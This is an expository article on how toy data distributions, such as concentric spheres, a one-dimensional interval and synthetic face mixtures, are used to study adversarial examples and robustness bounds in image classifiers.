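# Toy data distributions for studying adversarial examples and generalisation in neural networks

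## What counts as an adversarial example when the data distribution is known

A toy data distribution is a synthetic source of labelled data. An explicit formula or a short program generates every point, so researchers know each point's correct label and the exact shape of each class. They use toy distributions to study adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a classifier gets wrong. In the familiar case, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts that a person can hardly see, and a neural network that had named the object correctly names something else. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in 2013, but Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues point out in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) that work on spam filters had raised the problem much earlier.

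Nobody has settled why adversarial examples exist. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured vulnerability across image resolutions but left open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the design of the networks. The two are hard to separate with photographs because nobody has a formula for the distribution that photographs come from. The geometry of a toy distribution is known because the researcher specifies it.

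### Classifiers, distances and attacks

A classifier is a function h that takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and returns a label. The length n is called the input dimension. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 28 by 28 grey values, so n = 784. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, to lower a loss, which is a score that rises as the classifier's output moves further from the correct label. The training error is the share of training inputs that the trained classifier gets wrong. The test error is the same share for inputs not used in training, and it estimates the error rate on the whole distribution.

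An attacker adds a perturbation δ to x to obtain x′ = x + δ. Most papers measure the size of δ with one of two norms. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. The two norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 (about 0.031) gives an l2 norm of about 1.74, while changing one value by 0.5 gives an l2 norm of only 0.5. But the one-value change is about sixteen times as large in the l-infinity norm. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed under a specified norm.

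The standard way to look for a bad perturbation is the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it out for CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255:

δᵗ = proj( δᵗ⁻¹ + α · sign(∇L) )

The attack starts from a random perturbation within the budget. It computes the gradient ∇L, which gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel value, and moves each value by a fixed step α in that direction. It then projects any value more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit. The attack repeats this process, for 40 steps in the evaluation. Ordinary training also uses the gradient of the loss, but it holds the data fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. Adversarial training attacks the training images during training, using ten steps per image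 with α = 2/255, and trains the network on the results.

PGD searches for errors and can miss them. Finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case, so a failed attack does not prove that there was no error to find. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) make this point about their own experiments in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Measured accuracy is typically about one percentage point lower under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, than under PGD alone. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues classified 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The 73.71% is an upper estimate, since a better attack could only lower it.

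### The error set and the distance to it

The error set E contains every input x whose predicted label h(x) differs from its true label c(x). Its probability under the data distribution, μ(E), is the error rate. Gilmer and colleagues also consider d(E), the average l2 distance from a random data point to the nearest member of E. Adversarial examples are puzzling because μ(E) and d(E) are both small, meaning that errors are rare but most data points are close to one. A related quantity is the probability that a random data point lies within ε of E. In their experiments, the distances to E cluster tightly around the average, so d(E) is roughly the value of ε at which half of the points become vulnerable.

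Robust radius and robust accuracy are also common measures. The robust radius of an input is the distance from it to the nearest point where the classifier's label changes. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call robust accuracy astuteness and define it, for an input x with label y, as the probability that h(x′) = y for all x′ within ε of x.

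These measures are not interchangeable, because each rests on a different idea of what an adversarial example is.

### Three definitions

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) groups the definitions in the literature by what the classifier's output on the perturbed input x′ must differ from. All of the definitions require x′ to lie within the perturbation budget of the original input x.

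- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier contradicts its own answer on the original. The true label plays no part.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong for x′ itself, so the perturbation has carried the input into E.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the true label of the original. The idea is that x′ is a damaged copy of x, and the task is to recover the label of x.

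The robust radius uses the prediction-change definition, d(E) uses the error-region definition, and robust accuracy uses the corrupted-instance definition. Two papers can therefore correctly report different robustness for the same classifier.

A one-dimensional example shows how the definitions differ. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the true label is A below 0.5 and B from 0.5 upwards. A classifier with its threshold at exactly 0.5 makes no errors. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the point 0.45 can be moved to 0.52, which changes the classifier's answer from A to B. The moved point is an adversarial example under the prediction-change definition, and also under the corrupted-instance definition, because B differs from the true label of 0.45. It is not one under the error-region definition, because B is the correct label of 0.52. No other point is an adversarial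 example under that definition either, because the error region E is empty.

The adversarial risk is the probability that a random point has an adversarial example within the budget. For three classifiers on this interval, simple arithmetic gives:

| Classifier (budget 0.1) | Error rate | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
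| Threshold at 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Always answers A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The error-region column does not show that risk jumps when the threshold moves above 0.5. A threshold at 0.5 + t has a risk of 0.2 + t for every small positive t, but a risk of zero when t is zero. So arguments that a small error rate puts errors near most points, such as the one Gilmer and colleagues give for concentric spheres, do not apply to a perfect classifier. The bottom row shows why prediction change is not enough on its own, since a classifier that ignores its input is perfectly stable but wrong half the time.

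The corrupted-instance definition can assign a high risk to a classifier that labels every input correctly. The interval is a mild case, and Gourdeau and colleagues give an extreme one in which the input is a string of bits and the label depends on whether the sum of certain chosen bits is odd or even. Flipping any one chosen bit changes the true label, so the perfect classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 at every budget of one bit or more. The two definitions also differ more as the budget grows. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), once the attacker can reach the whole input space, a constant classifier has the lowest corrupted-instance risk, while the true labelling has the lowest error-region risk.

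The error-region definition also has a drawback, since it needs the true label of points that never appear in the data. Gourdeau and colleagues describe data in which the first two bits always agree and the label equals one of them, so no number of training examples reveals which. A learner can pick either bit and make no errors on the distribution, but flipping either of those bits produces an input on which the two candidate rules disagree. Averaged over the two possible true rules, the error-region risk of any classifier is at least one half. They still prefer this definition because they want an attack to count only where the classifier is wrong. The corrupted-instance definition needs only the label of x, and it still works when classes overlap and the label is partly random, so that no true-label function c exists.

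Diochnos and colleagues show that the gap between definitions can be large for an ordinary learning algorithm. Their inputs are random strings of 100 bits, and the true label is "yes" when every bit in some target set equals 1. The algorithm starts with the rule "all 100 bits must equal 1" and drops a bit whenever a "yes" example contradicts it. With a target set of 20 bits or more, "yes" examples are so rare that the training data almost never contain one, and the algorithm keeps its initial rule. Changing that rule's answer takes about 50 flips on average, because about half of the bits start at 0. An attacker can reach an input that the rule gets wrong by setting just the target bits to 1, which takes about 10 flips for a 20-bit target. In that case, the learned rule looks about five times as robust under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions as it does under the error-region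 definition.

### Why the definitions nearly agree on images

Most work on photographs ignores the differences between these definitions, usually with good reason. Diochnos and colleagues use the term truth proximity for the assumption that small perturbations never change the true label, so that c(x′) = c(x). Under this assumption, the corrupted-instance and error-region conditions are identical. If the classifier is also right on the original, so that h(x) = c(x), the prediction-change condition is equivalent to both. These two assumptions nearly always hold for an accurate image classifier under a tiny perturbation budget, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues treat the three definitions as almost equivalent in practice.

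Truth proximity is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is good but incomplete. Yang and colleagues measured the l-infinity distance between the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels and found 0.212, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. A perturbation within the budget therefore cannot turn one of these images into another with a different label, but it can still produce a new image that a person would label differently. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people and GPT-4, a commercial AI model, the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong, and judged that 727 of them no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of those 727, the network and most of the people gave the same new answer. In these cases, as in the interval example, x′ has crossed a real class boundary and the classifier's label has changed accordingly,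 but the benchmark counts the new label as an error. Excluding all 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The three people were members of the research team, so the exact count deserves little weight. The attacks also targeted an adversarially trained network, and earlier work suggests that attacks on such networks fool people more readily. The definitions are almost interchangeable for ordinary networks at small perturbation budgets, but for the most robust networks they have begun to differ in which examples they count as adversarial.

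### What a toy distribution offers, and what it costs

On a toy distribution, a formula gives the label c(x′) wherever the designer has defined c, so no human judgement is needed. All three risks therefore have exact values, and any disagreement between them comes from the problem itself.

A known distribution also provides unlimited samples. The CIFAR-10 test set, with 10,000 images, is too small to measure an error rate of one in a million. Gilmer and colleagues drew 20 million fresh points to test a single network. They could also write down a network that provably separates their two classes, so the trained network's errors could not be explained by the model being too weak for the task. More generally, a known distribution has a known Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate. Even this classifier makes errors if the classes overlap. Comparing a trained network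 with it distinguishes errors caused by training from those caused by the difficulty of the data.

The last advantage of a toy distribution is that its designer can change the dimension, the separation between classes and the symmetry one at a time and observe the effect of each. Real datasets differ in many ways at once. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers, observe that most properties of data are hard to change independently. Reducing the number of dimensions, for instance, also removes features that separate the classes. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares variants of MNIST with the same distance between classes and reports that a smoothed version was less robust than both the original and a black-and-white version, so distance between classes cannot fully explain robustness.

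A result proved on a known distribution comes with no assurance that it applies to real data. Xiong and colleagues find that most formal derivations in the field rest on simple synthetic models with assumptions that real datasets do not meet. Diochnos and colleagues concede that their own bounds, like the others proved by 2018, do not cover distributions of images. In photographs, a "small" perturbation is one that people barely notice, which is why a changed answer looks like a mistake. A sphere or an interval has no such perceptual standard, so the designer decides what perturbation budget is fair. A theorem about a budget of 0.1 in that setting needs a separate argument before it applies to a budget of 8/255 for images.

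Research of this kind raises three questions. The first is which distributions people have used, and which explanation of adversarial examples each one supports or refutes. The second is how symmetry affects learning and robustness, for example when shifting an image sideways by any amount leaves its label the same. The third and hardest is which of the assumptions behind these distributions hold for natural images, since only the conclusions that rest on those assumptions carry over.

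## Concentric spheres: how rare errors end up close to every point

Gilmer and colleagues built their toy distribution from two spheres with the same centre, an inner one of radius 1 and an outer one of radius R = 1.3. Every data point lies on the surface of one of the spheres, and its label identifies which one. To generate a point, they draw a vector z of n independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide it by its Euclidean norm. Because the distribution of z favours no direction, the result is equally likely to be anywhere on the unit sphere. They then multiply the point by 1.3 with probability 1/2. The main experiments use n = 500. They chose the value of R arbitrarily and did not explore how the gap between the spheres affects the results.

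A simple hand-written rule solves the task by adding up the squares of the inputs and comparing the total with a threshold between 1 and 1.69. Points with different labels are always at least 0.3 apart. Points with the same label are usually much further apart, because two random directions in 500 dimensions are almost at right angles. The typical distance between two inner points is therefore about √2, or 1.41, and the closest pair among 10,000 random inner points was 1.25 apart.

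One popular hypothesis was that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the surface that the data occupy. To test it, Gilmer and colleagues designed an attack that never leaves the sphere. It runs PGD with steps of 0.01 and rescales the point to its original length after each step. The search for a nearby error stops at the first one it finds, while the search for the worst error runs for all 1,000 steps. The true label cannot change during the attack, so the three definitions of an adversarial example agree for any starting point that the classifier gets right.

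### A network with no measurable error rate

The first network had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It trained on 50 million points without repeating any. It then made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

The attack still found errors on the spheres themselves. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, it reached an error at an average straight-line distance of 0.18, about an eighth of the typical distance between two inner points. These errors therefore cannot come from leaving the data manifold. A shortage of training data in the usual sense cannot explain them either, because the loss on fresh points was below 10⁻⁹.

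The effect depended on dimension. Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training with n = 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Below n = 100, the attack eventually stopped finding errors in the networks, although it may have missed some. At n = 100 the average distance settled at about 0.7, compared with 0.18 at n = 500.

### An ellipsoid that is wrong along every axis

A ReLU network is hard to analyse exactly, so the researchers also trained a "quadratic network", whose decision boundary has a formula. This network multiplies the input by a matrix W, squares each entry of the result and adds up the squares. It then multiplies the sum by a learned number w and adds a negative learned number b. If the output is positive, the network classifies the input as being on the outer sphere.

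Any matrix acts as a rotation, followed by a stretch along each axis, followed by another rotation. The last rotation does not affect a sum of squares. If z is the input after the first rotation and sᵢ is the stretch along axis i, the output is w Σ sᵢ²zᵢ² + b. Dividing by −b gives the decision boundary

Σ αᵢ zᵢ² = 1, where αᵢ = w sᵢ² / (−b).

With positive coefficients, this is an ellipsoid centred at the origin, with half-length 1/√αᵢ along axis i. The classifier is perfect when the ellipsoid fits between the two spheres, so every half-length must be between 1 and R. This means every αᵢ must be in [1/R², 1], which is [0.592, 1] for R = 1.3.

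The condition is necessary. At the inner point with zᵢ = 1 and all other coordinates zero, the sum is αᵢ, so a coefficient above 1 produces an error. At the corresponding point on the outer sphere, the sum is R²αᵢ, so a coefficient below 1/R² produces an error. The condition is also sufficient. If no coefficient exceeds 1, the sum on the inner sphere is at most Σ zᵢ² = 1, and if none is below 1/R², the sum on the outer sphere is at least 1.

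Training found a perfect solution with unlimited fresh data but not with one million training points, although the network trained on one million points made no errors on 10 million test points from each sphere. The paper is inconsistent about how wrong this network was, reporting 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰ in the text, but 394 wrong coefficients and 10⁻¹¹ in a figure caption. Either way, most of the coefficients are wrong, and random testing would be very unlikely to reveal it.

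The error rate can be so low because a typical point averages over all the coefficients. Write a random inner point as z = u/‖u‖, where the numbers uᵢ are independent standard normals. The network mislabels it when Σ αᵢuᵢ² > Σ uᵢ², which is the same as

X = Σ (αᵢ − 1) uᵢ² > 0.

Each uᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2, so X has mean m = Σ (αᵢ − 1) and variance s² = 2 Σ (αᵢ − 1)². If X is roughly normal, the error rate on the inner sphere is about Φ(m/s), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. For an accurate network, m is negative and |m| is several times larger than s. The formula in the paper's main text has the opposite sign and omits a square root, but the derivation in the appendix agrees with the one here.

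Suppose that 250 coefficients equal 1.2 and the other 250 equal 0.4. All 500 lie outside the allowed interval. On the inner sphere, m = 250 × 0.2 − 250 × 0.6 = −100 and s = √200 ≈ 14.1, so the normal approximation gives Φ(−7.07), or about 8 × 10⁻¹³. A Chernoff bound, which limits the probability of X > 0 by the average of exp(tX) for any positive t, avoids the approximation. Here it gives

P(X > 0) ≤ [(1 − 0.4t)(1 + 1.2t)]⁻¹²⁵.

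The bound is tightest at t = 5/6, where the bracket equals 4/3 and the bound is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The same calculation for the outer sphere gives about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸. The true error rate on the inner sphere is therefore at least 3,000 times smaller than the normal approximation gives. The approximation is poor this far into the tail, and the paper's estimates of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹ are best treated as rough.

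The errors are nevertheless close to typical points. Let A be the share of a point's squared length in the first 250 coordinates. A typical point has A = 0.5. On the inner sphere the network is wrong when 1.2A + 0.4(1 − A) > 1, which means A > 0.75. The attacker therefore has to enlarge the first 250 coordinates by about 22% and shrink the others by about 29%. If A is written as the squared sine of an angle, that angle increases from 45° to 60°. The point therefore turns through 15° and moves a straight-line distance of 2 sin(7.5°) ≈ 0.26. A typical coordinate is about 0.045 in size and changes by only about 0.01. All of these small changes increase A, and random sampling almost never produces such an arrangement.

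Training does not necessarily remove the wrong coefficients. Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network at a perfect solution and trained it further. The average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose, and the attack found errors after 1,000 steps. The average loss falls as the network becomes more confident on typical points, which can happen even when some coefficients leave the interval. A network can even ignore much of the input and still rarely make errors. With 1,000 hidden units on 2,000-dimensional spheres, at least half of the coefficients must be zero, yet the estimated error rates were 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

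### The isoperimetric bound

The ellipsoid shows how one kind of network can have rare errors close to typical points. Gilmer and colleagues then proved that, for any classifier, the error rate on the inner sphere limits how far its errors can be from typical points. The proof assumes that the data are spread evenly over the inner sphere, so that probability is proportional to surface area. It also assumes that the classifier makes some errors there, so μ(E) > 0, where E is the set of those errors and μ(E) is the probability that a random inner point is in E.

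The third ingredient is a theorem of geometry called an isoperimetric inequality. In the plane, a disc has the shortest boundary of any shape with the same area. On a sphere, among all sets of a given area, the region within a distance ε of the set is smallest when the set is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. Errors are therefore farthest from the average point when they form a cap.

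It remains to find how far away a cap of probability μ(E) is. In high dimension, any one coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is close to normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. Nearly all points therefore lie in a thin band around the equator, whichever pole defines it. A cap that contains a share μ(E) of the sphere begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n above the equator, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Typical points are near height zero, so they have to travel about that far:

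d(E) ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n.

For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 and √500 = 22.4, so the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about 0.10 for any classifier, wherever its errors lie.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Limit on d(E), n = 500 | Limit on d(E), n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 | 0.010 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.166 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.213 | 0.021 |
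| 1 in 100 million | 0.251 | 0.025 |

Doubling the distance at n = 500 requires cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in a million. On this dataset, a defence that leaves the error rate unchanged cannot move the errors beyond the limit.

To test how close the bound is to what happens in practice, the researchers compared it with 60 trained networks. They trained the small ReLU network, the quadratic network and an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters four times on each of five amounts of data, from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. At several stages of training, they estimated each network's error rate from a million random points and the distance to the nearest error from attacks starting at 100 points. The measured distances were close to the theoretical maximum for all three designs. A few slightly exceeded it, which can happen because the estimates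 are noisy and the attack does not always find the nearest error.

This comparison covers only networks inaccurate enough to show errors in a million samples, which excludes the fully trained ReLU network. For that network, an error rate of one in ten million would allow an average distance of about 0.23, and a lower rate would allow more, but the measured distance was 0.18. In the worked ellipsoid example, errors were at 0.26, while an error rate of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ would allow about 0.36. The errors of very accurate networks may therefore be closer than the geometry requires.

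The bound explains why most points are near an error once a network makes some errors, but not why a network trained on 50 million points still makes any. The same geometry also undermines attempts to detect adversarial examples by a distinguishing feature. Most mislabelled points on the sphere are close to points that the network labels correctly, so an error found by an attack need not differ in kind from one found by chance.

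### From one sphere to general theorems

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to any distribution with concentration of measure, where nearly all points lie close to any set of non-negligible probability. They measure this with a concentration function α(b), the largest probability that can remain more than a distance b from a set containing at least half of the distribution. If α(b) is tiny for a small b, the distribution is strongly concentrated.

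Their proof does not depend on knowing which shape is optimal. Suppose the error rate is greater than α(b), but no more than half of the distribution lies within b of an error. The remaining points then make up at least half of the distribution, so by the definition of α, all but a share of at most α(b) lies within b of them. The error set is larger than that share, so some error lies within b of a remaining point, which contradicts the fact that the remaining points are all further than b from any error. More than half of the distribution therefore lies within b of an error. Applying the definition of α to that region shows that all but a share of at most α(b₂) lies within b + b₂ of an error.

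For a family of distributions called normal Lévy families, α(b) is at most k₁exp(−k₂b²n) for constants k₁ and k₂, so the distance needed shrinks like 1/√n. The family includes uniform spheres, suitably scaled Gaussians and all lists of independent values, with distance measured by the share of entries that differ. If a classifier has a 1% error rate on inputs made of 784 independent values, as many as the pixels of an MNIST digit, the paper's concentration inequality implies that changing at most 65 values is enough to move at least half of the inputs into the error set. This bound doesn't apply to real digits, whose pixels are far from independent. The constants are worse than those from an isoperimetric inequality because the approach covers more distributions.

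These theorems prove that a nearby error exists, but an attacker still has to find it. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that do so in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. This holds whenever the error rate is at least one over some fixed power of that length.

Both Gilmer and colleagues and Mahloujifar and colleagues use the error-region definition in their main results, so a perfect classifier is exempt. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, removed that exemption by using the prediction-change definition. They assume that a generator turns a list of d normal random numbers, called the latent vector, into an image. The generator must be smooth: moving the latent vector by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt for some constant L. If no predicted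 class has more than half of the probability, the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

With η = 2L, this is 83%. After scaling, a typical image has length close to √d, so for d = 10,000 and L = 1, a perturbation of length 2 changes the label of most images of length about 100. The perturbed image can also stay within the generator's range, so the attacker need not leave the data distribution. If two classifiers rarely disagree, some perturbations must fool both, which is one possible explanation for why attacks transfer between networks.

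The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, so it would also apply to a person. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, no smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent vector can describe natural images. The theorem is also of little use for concentric spheres, because a generator for them must jump from radius 1 to radius 1.3. A more general version allows jumps, but it gives no information about perturbations shorter than the jump.

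A third approach appears in Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*. They use the corrupted-instance definition, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe it as prediction change. Their sphere theorem puts all the classes on a single unit sphere. It assumes that the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to class c and that the density of class c is nowhere more than V times the uniform density. A random point of that class is then either mislabelled or within a distance ε, measured along the sphere, of a different answer, with probability at least

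1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

If the two classes are the northern and southern halves of a 500-dimensional sphere, then V = 2, and with ε = 0.15 the probability is at least 99.5% even for a perfect classifier. But as in the earlier interval example, the perturbation moves the point across the true class boundary, so a correct answer on the moved point counts as a failure under the theorem.

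Their second theorem concerns images whose pixel values fill the unit cube, and its bound depends on U, the maximum density of a class. For l2 perturbations of size ε, the corresponding probability is at least 1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε). If U = 2, a perturbation of length 1 is enough for more than 99.9% of the class, in any dimension. If a class is instead confined to a smaller cube with sides of one half, U is at least 2⁷⁸⁴ in 784 dimensions, and the bound gives no information until ε exceeds about 9.3. The theorem does not apply to the concentric spheres at all, because their surfaces have no volume and so no finite U exists.

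| Source | Assumption about the data | Definition | Covers a perfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | Error region | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | Error region | No |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth function of Gaussian noise | Prediction change | Yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Bounded density on a sphere or cube | Corrupted instance | Yes |

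*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies isoperimetric arguments to networks with random weights. Whether natural images meet any of the assumptions in the table is an empirical question.

### A perfect classifier and a robust one

Gilmer and colleagues write that enough data and a suitable model can remove adversarial examples on the spheres, as happened with the quadratic network trained on unlimited data. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues overstate the inevitability results by writing that Gilmer and colleagues proved adversarial examples exist on this dataset even for an optimal classifier, which the original paper does not claim.

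Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, give the optimal solution. A classifier that labels x "inner" when the length of x is at most 1.15 and "outer" otherwise makes no errors on the spheres. It also withstands every l2 perturbation shorter than 0.15, including those that leave the spheres. No classifier can guarantee robustness to larger perturbations for both classes, because the spheres are only 0.3 apart. The isoperimetric limit therefore comes from a classifier's errors and does not apply to every classifier on the spheres.

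*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) shows that near-perfection is enough for this escape, which matters because learning from data rarely achieves exact perfection. Their method joins two training points with a line whenever the distance between them is below a threshold, then computes features from the resulting graph. The features are called "spectral" because they come from eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. In the simplest case, they record which connected cluster a point belongs to.

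On concentric spheres, two inner points are typically 1.41 apart, an inner and an outer point 1.64, and two outer points 1.84. Garg and colleagues set the perturbation budget at (R − 1)/8, which is 0.0375 here, and the threshold at √2 plus twice the budget, or about 1.49. Inner points then join into one cluster while outer points stay isolated. A perturbation within the budget is usually too small to change this, so a simple classifier can separate the two cases. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, fails on the same data because an outer point is usually closer to inner points than to other outer points.

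Garg and colleagues prove that the features fail only on a share of points that shrinks exponentially with n. This is consistent with the isoperimetric bound. If the error rate is about exp(−cn) for some constant c, then Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) grows like √(2cn), and dividing by √n gives a distance of about √(2c), which does not depend on n. A classifier can therefore keep its errors at a fixed distance in high dimension if its error rate falls exponentially with n.

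The guarantee is asymptotic and is weak at n = 500. About one inner point in a thousand is close enough to a given outer point for a perturbation of 0.0375 to create a line between them. One such line gives the outer point the features of the inner sphere, and with 1,000 inner training points, an attacker could do this to more than half of the outer points. At n = 2,000, only about three inner points in ten billion are close enough. More dimensions make the task easier for this method but made errors easier to find in the trained ReLU networks, so high dimension alone cannot explain the networks' failure.

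### Why random noise misses these errors

Errors can lie within 0.18 of most points even though 20 million random samples found none, because a random move is no more likely to reach an error than a new random sample. If a random point on the inner sphere moves a fixed distance along the sphere in a random direction, its endpoint is, by symmetry, also uniformly distributed on the sphere. The chance of landing on an error is therefore the error rate μ(E), whatever the distance. For the worked ellipsoid, this chance is below 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶, but a move of 0.26 from a typical point in a chosen direction reaches an error.

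Two-dimensional slices through the ReLU network's input space show the same pattern. In a slice spanned by two random directions, the decision boundary was nearly a circle midway between the spheres. In a slice spanned by two directions found by the attack, the network mislabelled the entire circle where the slice met the outer sphere. Slices of this second kind occupy a vanishingly small part of the space.

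The average over the sphere leaves open what happens around one fixed input. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider a point at distance ε from a flat decision boundary and add noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ. The chance of crossing the boundary is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For n = 500 and noise up to twice as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most about 3 × 10⁻³². Noise ten times as long as that perturbation still crosses at most 4% of the time. The length δ of a random noise vector is spread over all n directions, so the noise typically moves a point only about δ/√n towards the boundary. To cover the distance ε to the boundary, the noise must be roughly √n times as long as ε, or about 22 times as long at n = 500.

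*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian distributions, where half-spaces replace caps. If Gaussian noise produces an error 1% of the time, at least half of the noisy points lie within 2.33 standard deviations of an error. The noise vector is about √n standard deviations long in n dimensions, so in 500 dimensions these points are roughly ten times closer to an error than to the original input. A noticeable error rate under heavy noise therefore implies that small adversarial perturbations exist for many of the noisy inputs.

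Sutton and colleagues found a similar gap in image networks. They trained classifiers on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and for the median pair about 90% of test images had an adversarial perturbation. They tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images. When the random perturbations were up to twice as long as the adversarial one, at least one succeeded on 0.17% of the images. The share was 2.57% at five times the length and 40.57% at ten times.

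The last figure is much too high for the flat-boundary model. In 3,072 dimensions, noise ten times as long should cross a flat boundary at most once in ten million draws, so 2,000 draws should succeed on at most 0.02% of images. Either the boundaries bend around the images and can be crossed in many directions, or the gradient attack overestimated the distance to the nearest error. The model explains why small noise fails but does not accurately describe the effect of larger noise. On ImageNet photographs, which have about 150,000 input values, random noise at ten times the length succeeded on only 2.5% of the vulnerable images for one standard network and 1.4% for another.

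Training on random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial training. When Sutton and colleagues added large random perturbations to CIFAR-10 training images, the networks became much less accurate and remained about as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as before.

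## When the most accurate possible classifier is itself fragile

The concentric spheres have a perfect and robust classifier, so a network that is fragile there has not learned it. On other distributions, even the Bayes-optimal classifier may have a decision boundary close to most of the data. A network that learned this classifier exactly would be fragile because of the data rather than its training. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2021) tried to distinguish the two causes by constructing image datasets whose Bayes-optimal classifier they could compute and attack.

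Under the prediction-change definition used here, a classifier is fragile when its decision boundary lies close to typical inputs, even if no classifier is more accurate.

### Face images with a known optimal classifier

Each dataset comes from two mixtures of factor analysers, one per class. A factor analyser generates an image as

x = μ + Az + η

where μ is an average image, z is a short list of independent standard normal numbers, A is a matrix that converts them into coordinated changes across the pixels, and η is independent noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel. Without the noise, all the images would lie on a flat sheet through μ. The noise gives the sheet a slight thickness. A mixture draws each image from one of many such sheets, which together approximate a curved surface.

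Richardson and Weiss fitted one mixture to the smiling faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and another to the faces that were not smiling. They then sampled training and test images from the two mixtures. They did the same for 11 other attributes, such as wearing glasses, and for three pairs of MNIST digits. The sheets have ten dimensions for faces and six for digits. The model gives the probability density of any image under each class, and the Bayes-optimal classifier picks the class with the higher density. Its accuracy was close to 100% on every dataset.

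The datasets come in two versions. In the symmetric version, σ is 0.01 in every component of both classes. In the asymmetric version, each class also has one broad component, centred near the average image, with σ = 0.5. "Symmetric" here means that the two classes have equal variances, not that the labels stay the same when an image is shifted or rotated.

### Equal variances

The simplest symmetric case has two round Gaussian classes with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance D apart. The optimal classifier picks the nearer mean, so its boundary is a plane midway between them. Only noise along the line joining the means can move a point towards this plane, and that noise has standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions. If σ is much smaller than D, almost every point is about D/2 from the boundary. Richardson and Weiss illustrated this with noisy copies of two face pictures,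 each with 49,152 input values, where fooling the optimal classifier took large, visible changes.

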